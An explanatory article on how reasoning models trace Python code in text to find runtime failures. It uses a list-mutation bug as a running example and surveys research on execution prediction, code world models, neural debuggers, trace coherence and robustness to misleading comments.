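# How reasoning models simulate program execution and diagnose runtime failures

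## Running a program in text

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. Like other language models, it produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

When a programmer gives a reasoning model some code and asks why it crashes, the trace often contains something close to a run of the program. Working out a program's behaviour in text like this is called simulated execution. The model writes down the value of each variable, moves to the next line, updates the values and continues until it reaches the line that fails. Along the way it proposes causes for the crash and rejects some of them. Programmers do much the same with pencil and paper. Unless the model also has tools for running code, no computer executes the program, so every value in the trace is the model's own prediction and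 may be wrong.

### How checked answers lead to long traces

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the training of one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company started with an ordinary language model and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer can check. For a mathematics problem, the check compares the final answer with the known one. For a competition programming task, a compiler and test cases determine whether the submitted code works. The model received one reward for a correct result and another for putting its reasoning between the required markers, but none for the content of that reasoning.

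For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and the training algorithm scored each response against the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r_i is the reward of response i, and A_i is its "advantage", which sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that response. Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are correct and earn 1, the others earn 0, and the formatting reward is the same for all. The mean is 0.25, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The advantage applies to the whole response, including the reasoning, so a response that gets a variable wrong halfway through but still ends on the right answer earns as much as a flawless one.

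During this training, the model's responses grew steadily longer, and its accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-AI's researchers saw the model check its own work and try alternative approaches, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in its reflections. Nobody had given it examples of these habits to copy during this training. Training probably made the habits more common because responses that included them were more often correct.

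However, the habits may not have been new to the model. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that found internal signals for backtracking in models before any reasoning training. This suggests that the training mostly teaches a model when to use such abilities. Researchers disagree about whether it also adds new ones. Some find that the original model matches the trained one if it gets enough attempts at each problem, while others report solutions that the original model never produced.

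Most developers now train a model to imitate example traces before they reward it for correct answers. DeepSeek-AI adopted this order for DeepSeek-R1 because the traces of its predecessor, R1-Zero, were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. According to Hu and colleagues, the resulting traces follow a recognisable pattern in which the model restates the problem, breaks it into parts, and then reviews its work repeatedly before settling on an answer. When the model is diagnosing a crash, it can replace one explanation with another during these reviews.

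### A function that crashes

The following Python function should remove every zero from a list:

```python
def drop_zeros(xs):
    for i in range(len(xs)):
        if xs[i] == 0:
            xs.pop(i)
    return xs
```

Python counts positions from 0, so a list of three elements has positions 0, 1 and 2, and these are the values that `range(len(xs))` supplies for `i`. The call `xs.pop(i)` removes the element at position `i`, and everything after it moves one place to the left. On the list [4, 0, 7] the function crashes:

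| i | xs at the start of the pass | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [4, 0, 7] | xs[0] is 4, so nothing changes |
| 1 | [4, 0, 7] | xs[1] is 0, so the function removes it and leaves [4, 7] |
| 2 | [4, 7] | xs[2] does not exist, and Python raises IndexError |

Each row records a program state, which is the values of all variables and the place reached in the code at one moment of the run. The last row depends on an easily forgotten rule that Python evaluates the expression after `in` only once, before the first pass (section *7.3 The for statement* of the Python reference manual). The loop therefore still reaches `i` = 2 after the list has shrunk to two elements.

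In the Python documentation, an exception is an error detected while a program is running. According to the *Built-in Exceptions* page, Python raises `IndexError` when a program uses a position outside a sequence. The crash is a runtime failure, a fault that appears only when the program runs. An endless loop is another example. `drop_zeros` works on many lists, and a syntax check would find no errors because the code is valid Python.

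Python reports the error at the line `if xs[i] == 0`, but the root cause, the fault that led to the failure, occurred one pass earlier, when `xs.pop(i)` shortened a list whose length the loop had already read. A programmer who looked only at the failing line might make the function check that `i` is smaller than `len(xs)` before it reads `xs[i]`. This would stop the crash, and the function would correctly turn [4, 0, 7] into [4, 7]. But it would turn [0, 0, 5] into [0, 5], because the first removal moves the second zero to position 0, which the loop has already checked.

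### Testing explanations without running anything

In debugging, a hypothesis is a proposed cause that some observation could rule out. Zeller's textbook chapter *Scientific Debugging* describes a procedure, borrowed from the natural sciences, for finding the causes of failures. The programmer observes the failure, forms a hypothesis consistent with it, derives a prediction and tests it by experiment. The programmer refines the hypothesis if the prediction holds and looks for another if it fails. The final hypothesis counts as a diagnosis when it explains the earlier observations, including the failure, and predicts later ones, such as the failure's disappearance after a repair.

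Zeller's example is a sorting program that prints "0 11" when it should print "11 14". One of his hypotheses is that the data are still correct when the sorting routine begins. He pauses the program there with a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program, and finds three elements instead of two, so he rejects the hypothesis. He also advises programmers to keep a written log of hypotheses, predictions and results. A reasoning trace can look much like such a log, but a model that works only in text has to get its results by simulating the program rather than running it, as Zeller does.

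Here is how that might go for `drop_zeros`, starting from three hypotheses that all fit the crash on [4, 0, 7].

One possible cause is that the range runs one step too far, a common mistake that produces an IndexError on the last pass of a loop. If that were the cause, a list without zeros would crash as well, so the model simulates the function on [4, 7, 1]. `i` takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and the list keeps its three elements, so every position exists. The function returns [4, 7, 1], which rules out the hypothesis.

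Tracing [4, 7, 0] also rules out the hypothesis that any zero causes the crash. The first two passes change nothing, and the third removes the zero. No further pass follows, so the function returns [4, 7] without an error.

Perhaps a zero causes the crash only when it comes before the last position. This hypothesis fits all three lists so far and predicts a crash on a new one, [0, 5]. In the simulated run, the first pass removes the zero and leaves [5], and the second pass crashes as predicted when it tries to read `xs[1]`, which no longer exists.

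In a case this small, a general argument can back up the test. If a list of n elements has a zero before the last position, the loop removes the first such zero, leaving at most n − 1 elements, at positions 0 to n − 2. The loop still continues toward position n − 1, so it must eventually look up a position that no longer exists. If there is no zero before the last position, the function removes nothing until the final pass, and every lookup succeeds. The function therefore crashes on exactly the lists that the hypothesis predicts.

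Each of these verdicts depended on a correct simulated run. If the model had assumed, while working through [0, 5], that Python recalculates the range after each removal, the loop would have seemed to stop after one pass and return [5] without the predicted crash. The model would then have rejected the true cause because of a test that seemed sound. If it had instead taken `range(3)` to include 3, the run on [4, 7, 1] would have seemed to crash, and the model would have kept the false off-by-one explanation.

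In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) had reasoning models predict the results of Python programs, then looked for the step where each failed trace went wrong. In one case, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet read `range(-11, 0, -1)` as counting from −11 up to −1 and simulated a loop over those numbers. The step of −1 makes Python count down, and −11 is already below the stopping value of 0, so the range is empty and the loop body never runs.

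A user's crash report can help a model catch mistakes in its simulation, because it records a real run. If the model wrongly recalculated the range while tracing the reported input, [4, 0, 7], its trace would finish without an error. This would contradict the report and give the model a reason to check its work. The model has no such report for the new inputs it invents to distinguish between hypotheses.

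### From printed numbers to written states

Researchers were training neural networks to predict what programs do before reasoning models existed. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained a small recurrent network, a kind that reads its input in sequence, to read a short program character by character and produce the number it prints, without writing intermediate steps. One such program starts with 8584, adds 920 eight times, then adds 1500 and 7567, and prints 25011. The programs could contain loops but not nested loops, and the network was given the correct earlier digits when each digit was scored, which inflated its measured accuracy. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to write each executed line followed by the values of the local variables. They called this text a scratchpad, and the model could look up earlier states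 in it. On 200 simple artificial programs, accuracy after training was 41.5% with the scratchpad and 20% without it. The scratchpad helped only with enough training examples, and a model trained to use it on just 374 tasks of human-written code did worse than one that answered directly. With much more training data, the scratchpad model reproduced almost 42% of the real runs exactly, including every line and value. Nye and colleagues suggested that models could next learn to use the scratchpad from rewards for correct answers, which is close to what DeepSeek-AI later did.

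*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of this ability. It consists of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with an input and the output from a real run. In output prediction, the model sees the function and the input and must state what the function returns. In input prediction, it sees the function and the output and must find an input that produces that output. One function strips any letters "a" from the end of a string and then any letters "e". Given "xxxxaaee", it returns "xxxxaa", because the string does not yet end in "a" when the first step runs, but GPT-4 answered "xxxx". GPT-4 scored 63% on output prediction when it answered directly and 81.9% when it reasoned step by step first. Gu and colleagues kept the functions easy, with little arithmetic, and removed every case that ended in an uncaught exception, so the benchmark contains no crashes of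 the `drop_zeros` kind. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) measured about 99% for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the original questions, but GPT-5.2 did much worse once they altered the inputs.

### Three views of what the models are doing

This progress may show that models learn to simulate execution. Supporters of this view can cite the scratchpad results and code world models, which are language models that learn from logs of real runs to predict the program state after each executed line. Others hold that the text only resembles execution, and that a model can produce a plausible run from patterns in familiar code without following the program's rules. Spiess and colleagues consider the question unresolved. A third view is that a diagnosis should rest on running the program, regardless of what happens inside the model, because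 an interpreter supplies the true states. Gu and colleagues acknowledged that an interpreter could do their output-prediction task, but argued that a good code model should be able to follow a program much as a strong programmer does.

The disagreement is about where simulated runs go wrong and whether models can predict crashes without being told to expect one. It is also about how often models drop a correct hypothesis or keep a false one, and whether a reader could tell from the trace.

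## The view that models learn to simulate execution

A Python interpreter runs a program in small steps. At each step there is a current program state and a line to run next, and the rules of the language determine the state that follows. When `drop_zeros` reaches `xs.pop(i)` with `xs` = [0, 5] and `i` = 0, the list always becomes [5]. If s_t is the state after t steps and c_t is the line that runs next, then:

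s_(t+1) = F(s_t, c_t)

The function F is the same for every program in the language, except programs that use random numbers, the clock or a network connection. Their next state also depends on something outside the program.

The main reason to expect that a model could learn to simulate execution is that each kind of line follows the same rules in every program. A model that had learned those rules could apply them to a program it had never seen. Training examples are easy to produce, because a computer can run millions of programs and log every state. Each step is also easier if the model writes the states down, since it then only has to read the latest state and apply one line to it.

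Errors build up as a model simulates more steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets n steps in a row right with probability p^n. At 99% accuracy per step, it gets a run of 100 steps right only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it does so 90% of the time. A model can therefore simulate individual steps quite accurately and still fail on most long programs.

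### Learning from execution records

Nye and colleagues' scratchpad was an early test of this idea. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) lists several successors, including CodeExecutor and NExT (2024). CodeExecutor is a model that learned to write out complete runs. NExT, a method by Ni, Allamanis and colleagues, used explanations grounded in real runs to improve code reasoning and repair.

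Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) at Meta applied the idea on a much larger scale in *CWM*, which presents a 32-billion-parameter code world model of the same name. They collected Python functions from online sources, generated inputs automatically, ran the functions and logged the local variables at every line. This produced execution records for more than 120 million functions. They gathered further records from solutions to programming contests and from software projects' own tests. The records leave out global variables and outside effects, such as changes to files.

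Each record alternates between states and lines of code. With ordinary words in place of the format's special separators, a record of `drop_zeros` on the list [0, 5] would look roughly like this:

```
call       {"xs": "[0, 5]"}           def drop_zeros(xs):
line       {"xs": ".."}               for i in range(len(xs)):
line       {"xs": "..", "i": "0"}     if xs[i] == 0:
line       {"xs": "..", "i": ".."}    xs.pop(i)
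line       {"xs": "[5]", "i": ".."}   for i in range(len(xs)):
line       {"xs": "..", "i": "1"}     if xs[i] == 0:
exception                             if xs[i] == 0:   IndexError
```

The braces hold the local variables just before the line on the right runs, and two dots mark an unchanged value. After training, the model receives only the source code and the call, and predicts the rest. The result is a state log, a prediction in the format of an execution record. The model must predict both which line runs next and the new values. To get the sixth row right, for example, it must predict that the loop continues to `i` = 1 even though the list now has only one element.

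On CRUXEval, about 97% of both the states and the lines in CWM's logs matched the real run exactly, and the final answer was right for 88% of the functions. To measure what the execution records contributed, Copet and colleagues trained smaller, 8-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of data. Adding the records raised output prediction accuracy from 44.6% to 73.9%, but input prediction accuracy only from 45.8% to 51.5%.

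CWM can also reason about a program in ordinary language. It scored 94.3% on CRUXEval output prediction with this free reasoning and 87.7% with state logs, but the reasoning used more than twice as many tokens (1,164 on average, against 497). Two of the team's examples suggest why neither method is always better. In one, a program changes a list while looping over it, as `drop_zeros` does. CWM's state log tracked every change and gave the right answer, while its free reasoning appeared to register the changes but still gave the wrong result. In the other, the state log failed because it had to produce the result of a complicated one-line expression in a single step, while the free reasoning split the expression into simpler parts and solved it.

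### Where state logs fail

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, examined CWM's mistakes in detail. The model simulated existing programs by writing state logs for the CRUXEval functions and for 723 cases from HumanEval, a set of problems normally used to test whether models can write code. It gave the right answer in 85.0% of the CRUXEval cases and 91.4% of the HumanEval cases.

Some failures happened because the answer reached Rahmani's limit of about 8,000 tokens before the state log was complete. The log needs new rows for every pass of a loop, so with nested loops over a text of n characters, the number of rows grows roughly with n². Truncation affected 0.8% of cases on CRUXEval and 4.1% on HumanEval, where it accounted for almost half of all failures.

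Rahmani attributes these failures to the cost of writing out every state, and not to mistakes in individual steps. That explanation does not fit every case. One truncated CRUXEval program contains this loop:

```python
for n in numbers[index:]:
    numbers.insert(index, n)
```

The program finishes and returns [-2, 4, -4], although Rahmani's catalogue describes it as an infinite loop over a growing list. `numbers[index:]` copies part of the list before the first pass, so the insertions do not lengthen the loop. CWM's log probably kept going because the model got this slicing rule wrong. This is much the same mistake as recalculating the range in `drop_zeros`, and a larger token budget would not have fixed it.

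Most of the wrong answers involved strings, or pieces of text. On CRUXEval, strings made up 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. On HumanEval, the figures were 17% and 44%, though the 44% comes from only 32 wrong answers. Many of these programs were short and had simple control flow. CWM made mistakes with built-in operations such as removing characters from the end of a string, centring it or converting it to lowercase.

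Rahmani's explanation is tokenisation, the step that cuts text into tokens before the model reads it. The same characters can end up in different tokens depending on what stands next to them. One of the failed programs uses `rsplit`, which cuts a string wherever a separator occurs, to divide "a-.-.b" at each "-.". The correct result is ['a', '', 'b'], with an empty string in the middle because the two separators are adjacent. On its own, the separator "-." is a single token with the number 14863. Inside the longer string, the tokeniser produces five tokens instead:

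| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| -. | "-." |
| a-.-.b | "a", "-", ".-", ".", "b" |

The token for "-." does not appear in the second row. A person sees the separator twice, but the model would need information about how each token is spelled to find it. CWM answered ['a', '-', 'b'].

To test whether strings themselves were the problem, Rahmani nested simple functions so that each one's output became the next one's input. For strings, Rahmani selected 15 functions that CWM could simulate correctly at least 90% of the time on their own, with an average of 95.3%. Accuracy fell to 75% with two nested functions, 58% with three, 39% with four and 25% with five. If the errors had been independent, accuracy with five would still have been about 79%, so something about the chains made each further step harder. Rahmani suggests that each operation can rearrange the tokens and leave the next one with less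 familiar input.

For the seven other types of data, including numbers, lists and dictionaries, CWM got every chain of five functions right. But there were only ten chains for each type, and the functions were easier than those for strings. One list function adds a 0 to the end, and one Boolean function returns its input unchanged, while the string functions include rotating a text and alternating its capitals. Some of the gap may therefore come from the harder operations and longer values in the string chains.

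CWM's results also limit how much tokenisation can explain. Rahmani's figures imply that, leaving truncation aside, CWM answered correctly for about 78% of the CRUXEval functions that return strings when it used state logs. Copet and colleagues tested the same model and tokeniser with free reasoning, and it made so few errors overall that it must have answered correctly for at least 88% of these functions, even if every error involved a string. Tokenisation makes strings harder, but the model can get around some of the difficulty when it can work in smaller pieces.

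Another of Rahmani's experiments supports this. Rahmani rewrote the programs that CWM had failed on, giving intermediate results their own variables and turning some string operations into loops over single characters. Accuracy on CRUXEval rose from 85.0% to 90.4%. Rahmani retested only the failed programs, so the result does not show whether rewriting would have made any correct answers wrong. The loops also lengthened the logs, which made truncation more likely. For the nested string functions, the gain was only 3 to 5 percentage points.

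### Keeping track over many steps

Rahmani's other main test removed strings and complicated operations altogether. Each program had five variables with small whole numbers as values, and each line shuffled them, as in this example:

```python
a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d
```

Python reads all the values on the right before it assigns any of them, so `a` takes the old value of `c`, `b` takes the old value of `e`, and so on. Such a rearrangement is called a permutation. The programs contained 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 of these lines, and CWM had to give the final values of all five variables.

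CWM's accuracy fell as the programs grew longer and collapsed beyond 64 steps. In the logs, the errors usually began when CWM wrote down the wrong next line of the program. It then applied a shuffle that did not come next, which made every later state wrong even if it carried out each shuffle correctly.

Rahmani then gave CWM the true next line at every step, so it had to predict only the resulting state. With this help, its accuracy at 128 steps was 90%. If any single mistake makes the final state wrong, this corresponds to about 99.9% accuracy per step, which is the level needed for runs of this length according to the p^n calculation.

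This is good evidence that CWM had learned the rule for this kind of line and could apply it repeatedly. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are known to have trouble tracking a changing state over long sequences. CWM avoids much of that trouble by writing out the full state after each line. This also makes its logs long, and shortening them could bring the problem back.

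However, the test only covers programs that move five numbers around, with no arithmetic, function calls or decisions. Rahmani concludes that such models can carry a state forward for "hundreds of steps", but the longest test had 128. CWM's difficulty with choosing the next line was also unusual. The programs had no branches or loops, so CWM only had to copy the next line from the source code, but it lost its place among dozens of lines that looked almost the same. Lines in ordinary code are easier to tell apart, but the next line often depends on the values of the variables, so a wrong value can make the simulation follow the wrong branch.

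Rahmani gave the same programs to GPT-5, and its accuracy also fell with length. Rahmani instructed GPT-5 to reply with only the final values, whereas CWM wrote out every state, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 would do if it could write out its steps.

### Neural debuggers

Programmers rarely follow a program line by line. With a debugger, they can pause at a chosen line and skip everything in between. Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, trained models to predict what a debugger would show. CWM predicts the effect of the next line of code, while a neural debugger receives a command and predicts the state in which the program would pause:

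| Command | Where the program pauses |
|---|---|
| Step into | At the very next line, even if it is inside another function |
| Step over | At the next line of the current function, after any function it calls has finished |
| Step return | Where the current function returns |
| Breakpoint | The next time the program reaches a chosen line |

In `drop_zeros`, a breakpoint at `xs.pop(i)` would take the model straight to the moment before the first element is removed, however many elements came before it. The researchers took the execution records CWM was trained on, picked commands at random and used the recorded states as the correct answers. They then trained CWM further on 50 billion tokens of this data.

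The resulting model predicted the next state exactly in more than 90% of cases for each of the four commands. It was more accurate on single steps than on jumps, and its accuracy fell as the jumps skipped more of the program. On CRUXEval, it jumped straight from the function call to the return value and was right 77.9% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the original CWM when it skipped the intermediate states. When the prompt also named the line that returns the value, accuracy rose to 83.2%. This is close to CWM's score with full state logs, even though the neural debugger wrote no intermediate states. Training on jumps apparently taught the model to do more of the computation internally or to find shortcuts to the answer, and these scores are consistent with both.

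Beck and colleagues also trained the model to run programs backwards, from a later state to one that could have come before it. A programmer tracing a crash back to its cause does something similar. The task generally has no single right answer. For example, many pairs of numbers have the same sum. The model found a working input for 66.5% of the CRUXEval functions.

The neural debugger predicted the line of code reliably, and most of its errors were in the values of variables and in what functions returned. This seems to contradict Rahmani, who found that CWM's weak point was choosing the line, but the difference probably comes from the programs tested. Beck and colleagues used ordinary functions and code from software projects, where lines are easier to tell apart and values can be complicated. Rahmani's permutation test used simple values and nearly identical lines. Neither result is a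 general account of where simulation fails.

### Simulation in ordinary language

A model that explains a crash to a user normally reasons in prose, not in a special format like state logs. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *CodeReasoner*, studied how Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, fails when it reasons in prose. They read 50 of its wrong answers on CRUXEval, chosen at random. The model usually described what the code does and then simulated running it. In 47 of the 50 answers, the description was sound and the error came in the simulation.

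In one of these cases, a function replaces letters in a string for as long as the string contains an "a" or "A". The model described this correctly. It then stated that "biec" contains an "a", simulated the loop and returned "boic", when the function should have returned "biec" unchanged. The finding fits the view that simulation is a separate skill, which a model can lack even when it understands the code. But CRUXEval functions are so short that they leave little to misunderstand. In a large program, misreading the code could account for many more of the errors.

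Tang and colleagues then tried to teach the missing skill. They had a language model write short programs around each method of Python's built-in data types, with varying combinations of loops and conditions. A larger reasoning model worked through these programs in prose, and the researchers trained the small model to imitate its checked solutions, from about 17,000 programs. Afterwards they rewarded the small model for correct answers, using the same group-based method as DeepSeek-AI.

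The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, which is based on a version of Qwen2.5 for code. The last three rows come from REval, a benchmark of questions about individual moments in a program's run.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output (CRUXEval) | 61.0% | 85.6% |
| Find an input (CRUXEval) | 66.0% | 86.3% |
| Say whether a given line runs | 78.6% | 86.4% |
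| Give a variable's type and value after a line | 51.7% | 67.2% |
| Name the next line to run | 49.7% | 51.4% |

These gains depended on the written steps. When the researchers made the model answer without them, its output prediction score was 53.8%, lower than before any training. The gains also depended on combining imitation with reward. After imitation alone, the model often produced very long or repetitive reasoning, and its score for finding inputs fell to 45.6%. Reward alone raised the output prediction score by less than 5 points.

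The model improved at giving the values of variables but barely improved at naming the next line. A larger version, with 14 billion parameters, did not improve at this either. A model can also become better at predicting a program's final output without becoming better at predicting its intermediate states. When Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3, a model from another developer, its accuracy at predicting outputs on CRUXEval rose from 39.3% to 71.0%, but its accuracy on variable values fell from 38.8% to 12.9%. The drop may partly reflect trouble with the question format, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model simply became a better simulator.

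The most capable general models do much better on short programs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* tested models without tools on 400 cases, most of them from programming contests. Each program had one input that led to a shorter run and another that led to a longer one. In one case, the longer run repeated a loop 1,002 times. GPT-5.6 Sol with a high reasoning setting performed best, correctly predicting 93.0% of the outputs for the shorter runs and 77.0% for the longer ones. On the longer runs, its accuracy in predicting the values of certain variables was 65.5% partway through a loop and 63.5% just after it. With reasoning at its minimum, those scores were 7.8% and 12.6%.

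One would expect reasoning to have a large effect if the models work through the program step by step, and it did. The lower scores for intermediate values are harder to interpret. A model that got its answers by simulation should be able to give those values, but the questions about them were also harder in other ways, since they required several values at once in a strict format.

### From predicting states to finding faults

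Evidence about state logs does not apply directly to the reasoning of general models. CWM has to list every line and every changed value. A general model can summarise a hundred passes of a loop in a sentence, go back to check a step or spell out a string letter by letter, so truncated logs and misplaced lines may be less of a problem for it. However, it can also skip a step that matters. Abdollahi and colleagues' study of general models sorts their errors into nine kinds. A correct output does not show that the steps before it agree with one another, which tests of coherence examine separately.

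Diagnosing a fault takes more than predicting states. Even a perfect state log of `drop_zeros` on [0, 5] shows only that the list shrinks and that a later line raises an IndexError, without marking the removal as the root cause. To find that cause, a model has to work from the function's intended behavior, generate other explanations and choose inputs that would distinguish between them. Much of the evidence for this view also comes from programs that finish normally, as those in CRUXEval do, and Tang and colleagues removed every program that crashed from their training data. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) describes newer data that includes error conditions among the logged events, with 1.3 million pairs of programs and execution records in 14 languages.

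So far, better simulation has brought only modest gains in repair. When Copet and colleagues added execution records to the training of their smaller models, output prediction improved by 29 points. But the models fixed 18.4% of the real software issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18.6% without the records. Adding examples of software agents at work, including attempts to fix bugs, raised the share to 22.1%. Beck and colleagues have not yet tried their neural debugger on repair.

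Maimon, Yoran and colleagues came closer to testing debugging in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026). They had a language model turn execution records into prose explanations and trained other models on these explanations, which raised the CRUXEval output score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 48.5% to 75.5%. They also trained a version of CWM both to solve contest problems and to predict what programs print. This version wrote a solution, simulated it on the example tests in the problem statement, compared the predicted outputs with the expected ones, and decided whether to submit the solution or change it.

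On one set of contest problems, the model solved 63.2% when it checked its programs by simulating their execution. A version of CWM trained only to solve the problems, without this checking, solved 60.8%. When real runs replaced the simulated ones, the model solved 65.3%, so simulation gave about half the benefit of running the code. After revision, 10.4% of all first solutions went from failing the hidden tests to passing them, while 5.0% went from passing to failing. The task was easier than most debugging because the problem statement supplied the expected output for every test.

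The gain also depended on the special training. When Maimon and colleagues applied the same procedure to the original CWM and to Qwen3-32B, a general reasoning model, their scores on these problems fell by 4.8 and 10.6 points, respectively. They found that the models had trouble predicting the outputs correctly and did not use the feedback from their own simulated tests.

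## The view that the text only resembles execution

The name `drop_zeros` suggests what the function returns. Given the list [4, 7, 0], a model could guess [4, 7] from the name alone and then write a trace of three loop passes that ends with that result. The guess would be correct for this list, and the trace would look like a run of the program. On [4, 0, 7], the model would again guess [4, 7] and miss that the function crashes.

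According to this view, much of what looks like simulation is prediction from a program's names and comments. Most code does roughly what these suggest, so a model can often predict a result without working it out. Training that rewards only the final answer does little to discourage this. *Thinking Machines* (2025) makes a similar argument about program states. Programs declare, update and use variables in very regular ways, and a model that has learned these patterns can continue them as if it were tracking the state. It no longer appears to track the state when a program departs from familiar templates.

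The argument matters most for debugging. Buggy code does not do what its name and comments suggest, so inferring behavior from them works on correct functions but tends to fail on the programs people need help with.

Researchers can check whether a model uses shortcuts by changing parts of a program that do not affect its execution. Python ignores comments, and renaming a variable throughout a function normally does not change any computed value, so neither change should alter the answer of a model that follows the program's rules. Researchers can also check whether the steps in a trace are consistent.

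La Malfa and colleagues studied this question before reasoning models appeared, in *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (2024). They asked GPT-4, Llama 3 and four other models to simulate programs without a compiler or interpreter, and looked for the most common reasons the models failed.

### Steps that do not fit together

*Assessing Coherency and Consistency of Code Execution Reasoning by Large Language Models*, which appeared at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026, introduces CES, a test in which a model simulates a program and predicts the values of variables along the way. The simulation counts as coherent if it obeys the basic logic of execution, even if some predicted values are wrong.

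Suppose a model simulates `drop_zeros` on [4, 7, 0] and misreads the last element as 7. It finds no zeros, removes nothing and returns [4, 7, 0]. The output is wrong, but the run is coherent because each step follows from the one before. Another model reads the last element correctly as 0 but writes that the condition `xs[i] == 0` is false. It skips the removal and still returns [4, 7], so its run is incoherent even though the output is right. A benchmark that scored only outputs would score the second model higher.

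The researchers tested 16 models, including three reasoning models, on HumanEval. Of all the simulated runs, 81.42% were coherent, and 46.92% of those coherent runs ended in the right output. About 38% of all runs were therefore coherent and right, 43% were coherent but wrong, and 19% were incoherent.

These figures do not fit the strongest version of the view. Most runs followed execution logic, and coherent runs with wrong outputs were more than twice as common as incoherent runs. However, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, two of the most capable models in the test, had the most incoherent runs, mostly because of shortcuts based on natural language. Capable models may be better at guessing a function's purpose from its name and description, which would let them skip the code more often. HumanEval has also been public since 2021, so these models may have memorized some of the answers.

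A model can reach the right answer through an incoherent trace. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives an example in which the small model Llama 3.2 predicts the output of a function called `numberOfPoints`. The function counts the different whole numbers covered by a list of ranges, including both ends of each range.

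The ranges [1, 3] and [5, 8] cover the numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8, so the function returns 7. Llama 3.2 first answered 8, and the researchers told it that this was wrong. In its second attempt, it wrote that the first range includes 1 and 2 and that the second includes 5, 6, 7 and 8. That makes six numbers, but the model answered 7, perhaps by trying the next number down from 8. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska nevertheless present this response as an example of sound reasoning.

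The CES study also examined whether a model that simulates a program correctly on one test does so on others. Different inputs can take different routes through the same code. `drop_zeros` never reaches `xs.pop(i)` on [4, 7, 1] or [8, 2, 3], but it does on [4, 7, 0]. The researchers compared routes by their prime paths. In software testing, a prime path is a stretch of the program's flow that visits no point twice, except that it may end where it began, and that is not part of a longer such stretch.

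The researchers rated each model's consistency as strong, weak or random. These labels seem to mean that strong reasoning holds up across tests that take different paths through the program, weak reasoning holds up only across tests that take the same path, and random reasoning does not hold up in either case. They rated 48.87% of the results as random and 45.37% as weak, leaving less than 6% as strong.

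This inconsistency could arise because models recognise some cases and guess at others, or because they simulate the code and make occasional mistakes. A model that had an independent 60% chance of simulating each run correctly would get all three tests of a program right only 22% of the time. The ratings therefore show that success on one test does little to predict success on the next, but they cannot establish the reason.

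### Finding bugs without running the code

The part of the CES study closest to crash diagnosis compares simulation with predicting whether a program has a bug, locating the bug and repairing it. The models hardly used execution reasoning in these three debugging tasks, although all of them seem to require understanding which lines run and how values move between them. The researchers attribute most of the successes to pattern matching, natural-language shortcuts or bugs already seen in training. They warn that such success may not carry over to unfamiliar bugs.

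`drop_zeros` removes elements from a list while looping over its positions. This mistake is well known, so a model could correctly diagnose it and suggest a good repair without simulating any of the loop. But recognizing the pattern would not be enough to determine that [4, 7, 0] is safe while [4, 0, 7] crashes, and it would not help with a bug unlike anything in the training data.

The finding also fits an earlier result by Copet and colleagues, whose models became much better at predicting outputs but did not fix more real software issues. If models repair code mainly by recognising faults, improving their simulation should have little effect on their repairs. However, only three of the 16 models in the CES study were reasoning models, and the others had less training in long step-by-step work.

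### Misleading comments

Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, measured how much a model's answer depends on text that has no effect on the program. They took 1,279 output-prediction questions, 800 from CRUXEval and 479 from LiveCodeBench, which uses people's solutions to programming contest problems. They altered the code in ways that should not change its result, and ran each altered program to confirm this.

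One alteration added misleading comments, such as "The loop's purpose is for clarity, not computation" above a loop that computes the entire result of a function called `minimumCost`. Another put similar messages into print statements. A third added a single false hint, such as "The return value is 3" beside a line that returns 2. The researchers also scrambled the code's structure by combining neutral names, convoluted conditions and code that never runs.

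The first tests covered 17 non-reasoning models. The table shows the average drop relative to each model's score on the unaltered code, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 25%.

| Alteration | Drop when answering directly | Drop when writing out steps |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled structure | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Misleading comments | 24.1% | 14.9% |
| Misleading print statements | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| False hint about the result | 19.7% | 6.2% |

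In the NeurIPS version of *CodeCrash*, accuracy fell by a weighted average of 23.2% when models answered directly and 13.8% when they wrote out the steps. Writing out the steps made the models harder to mislead, which suggests that the steps contribute to the answers. But the models still lost a substantial part of their accuracy to text that an interpreter would ignore or merely print.

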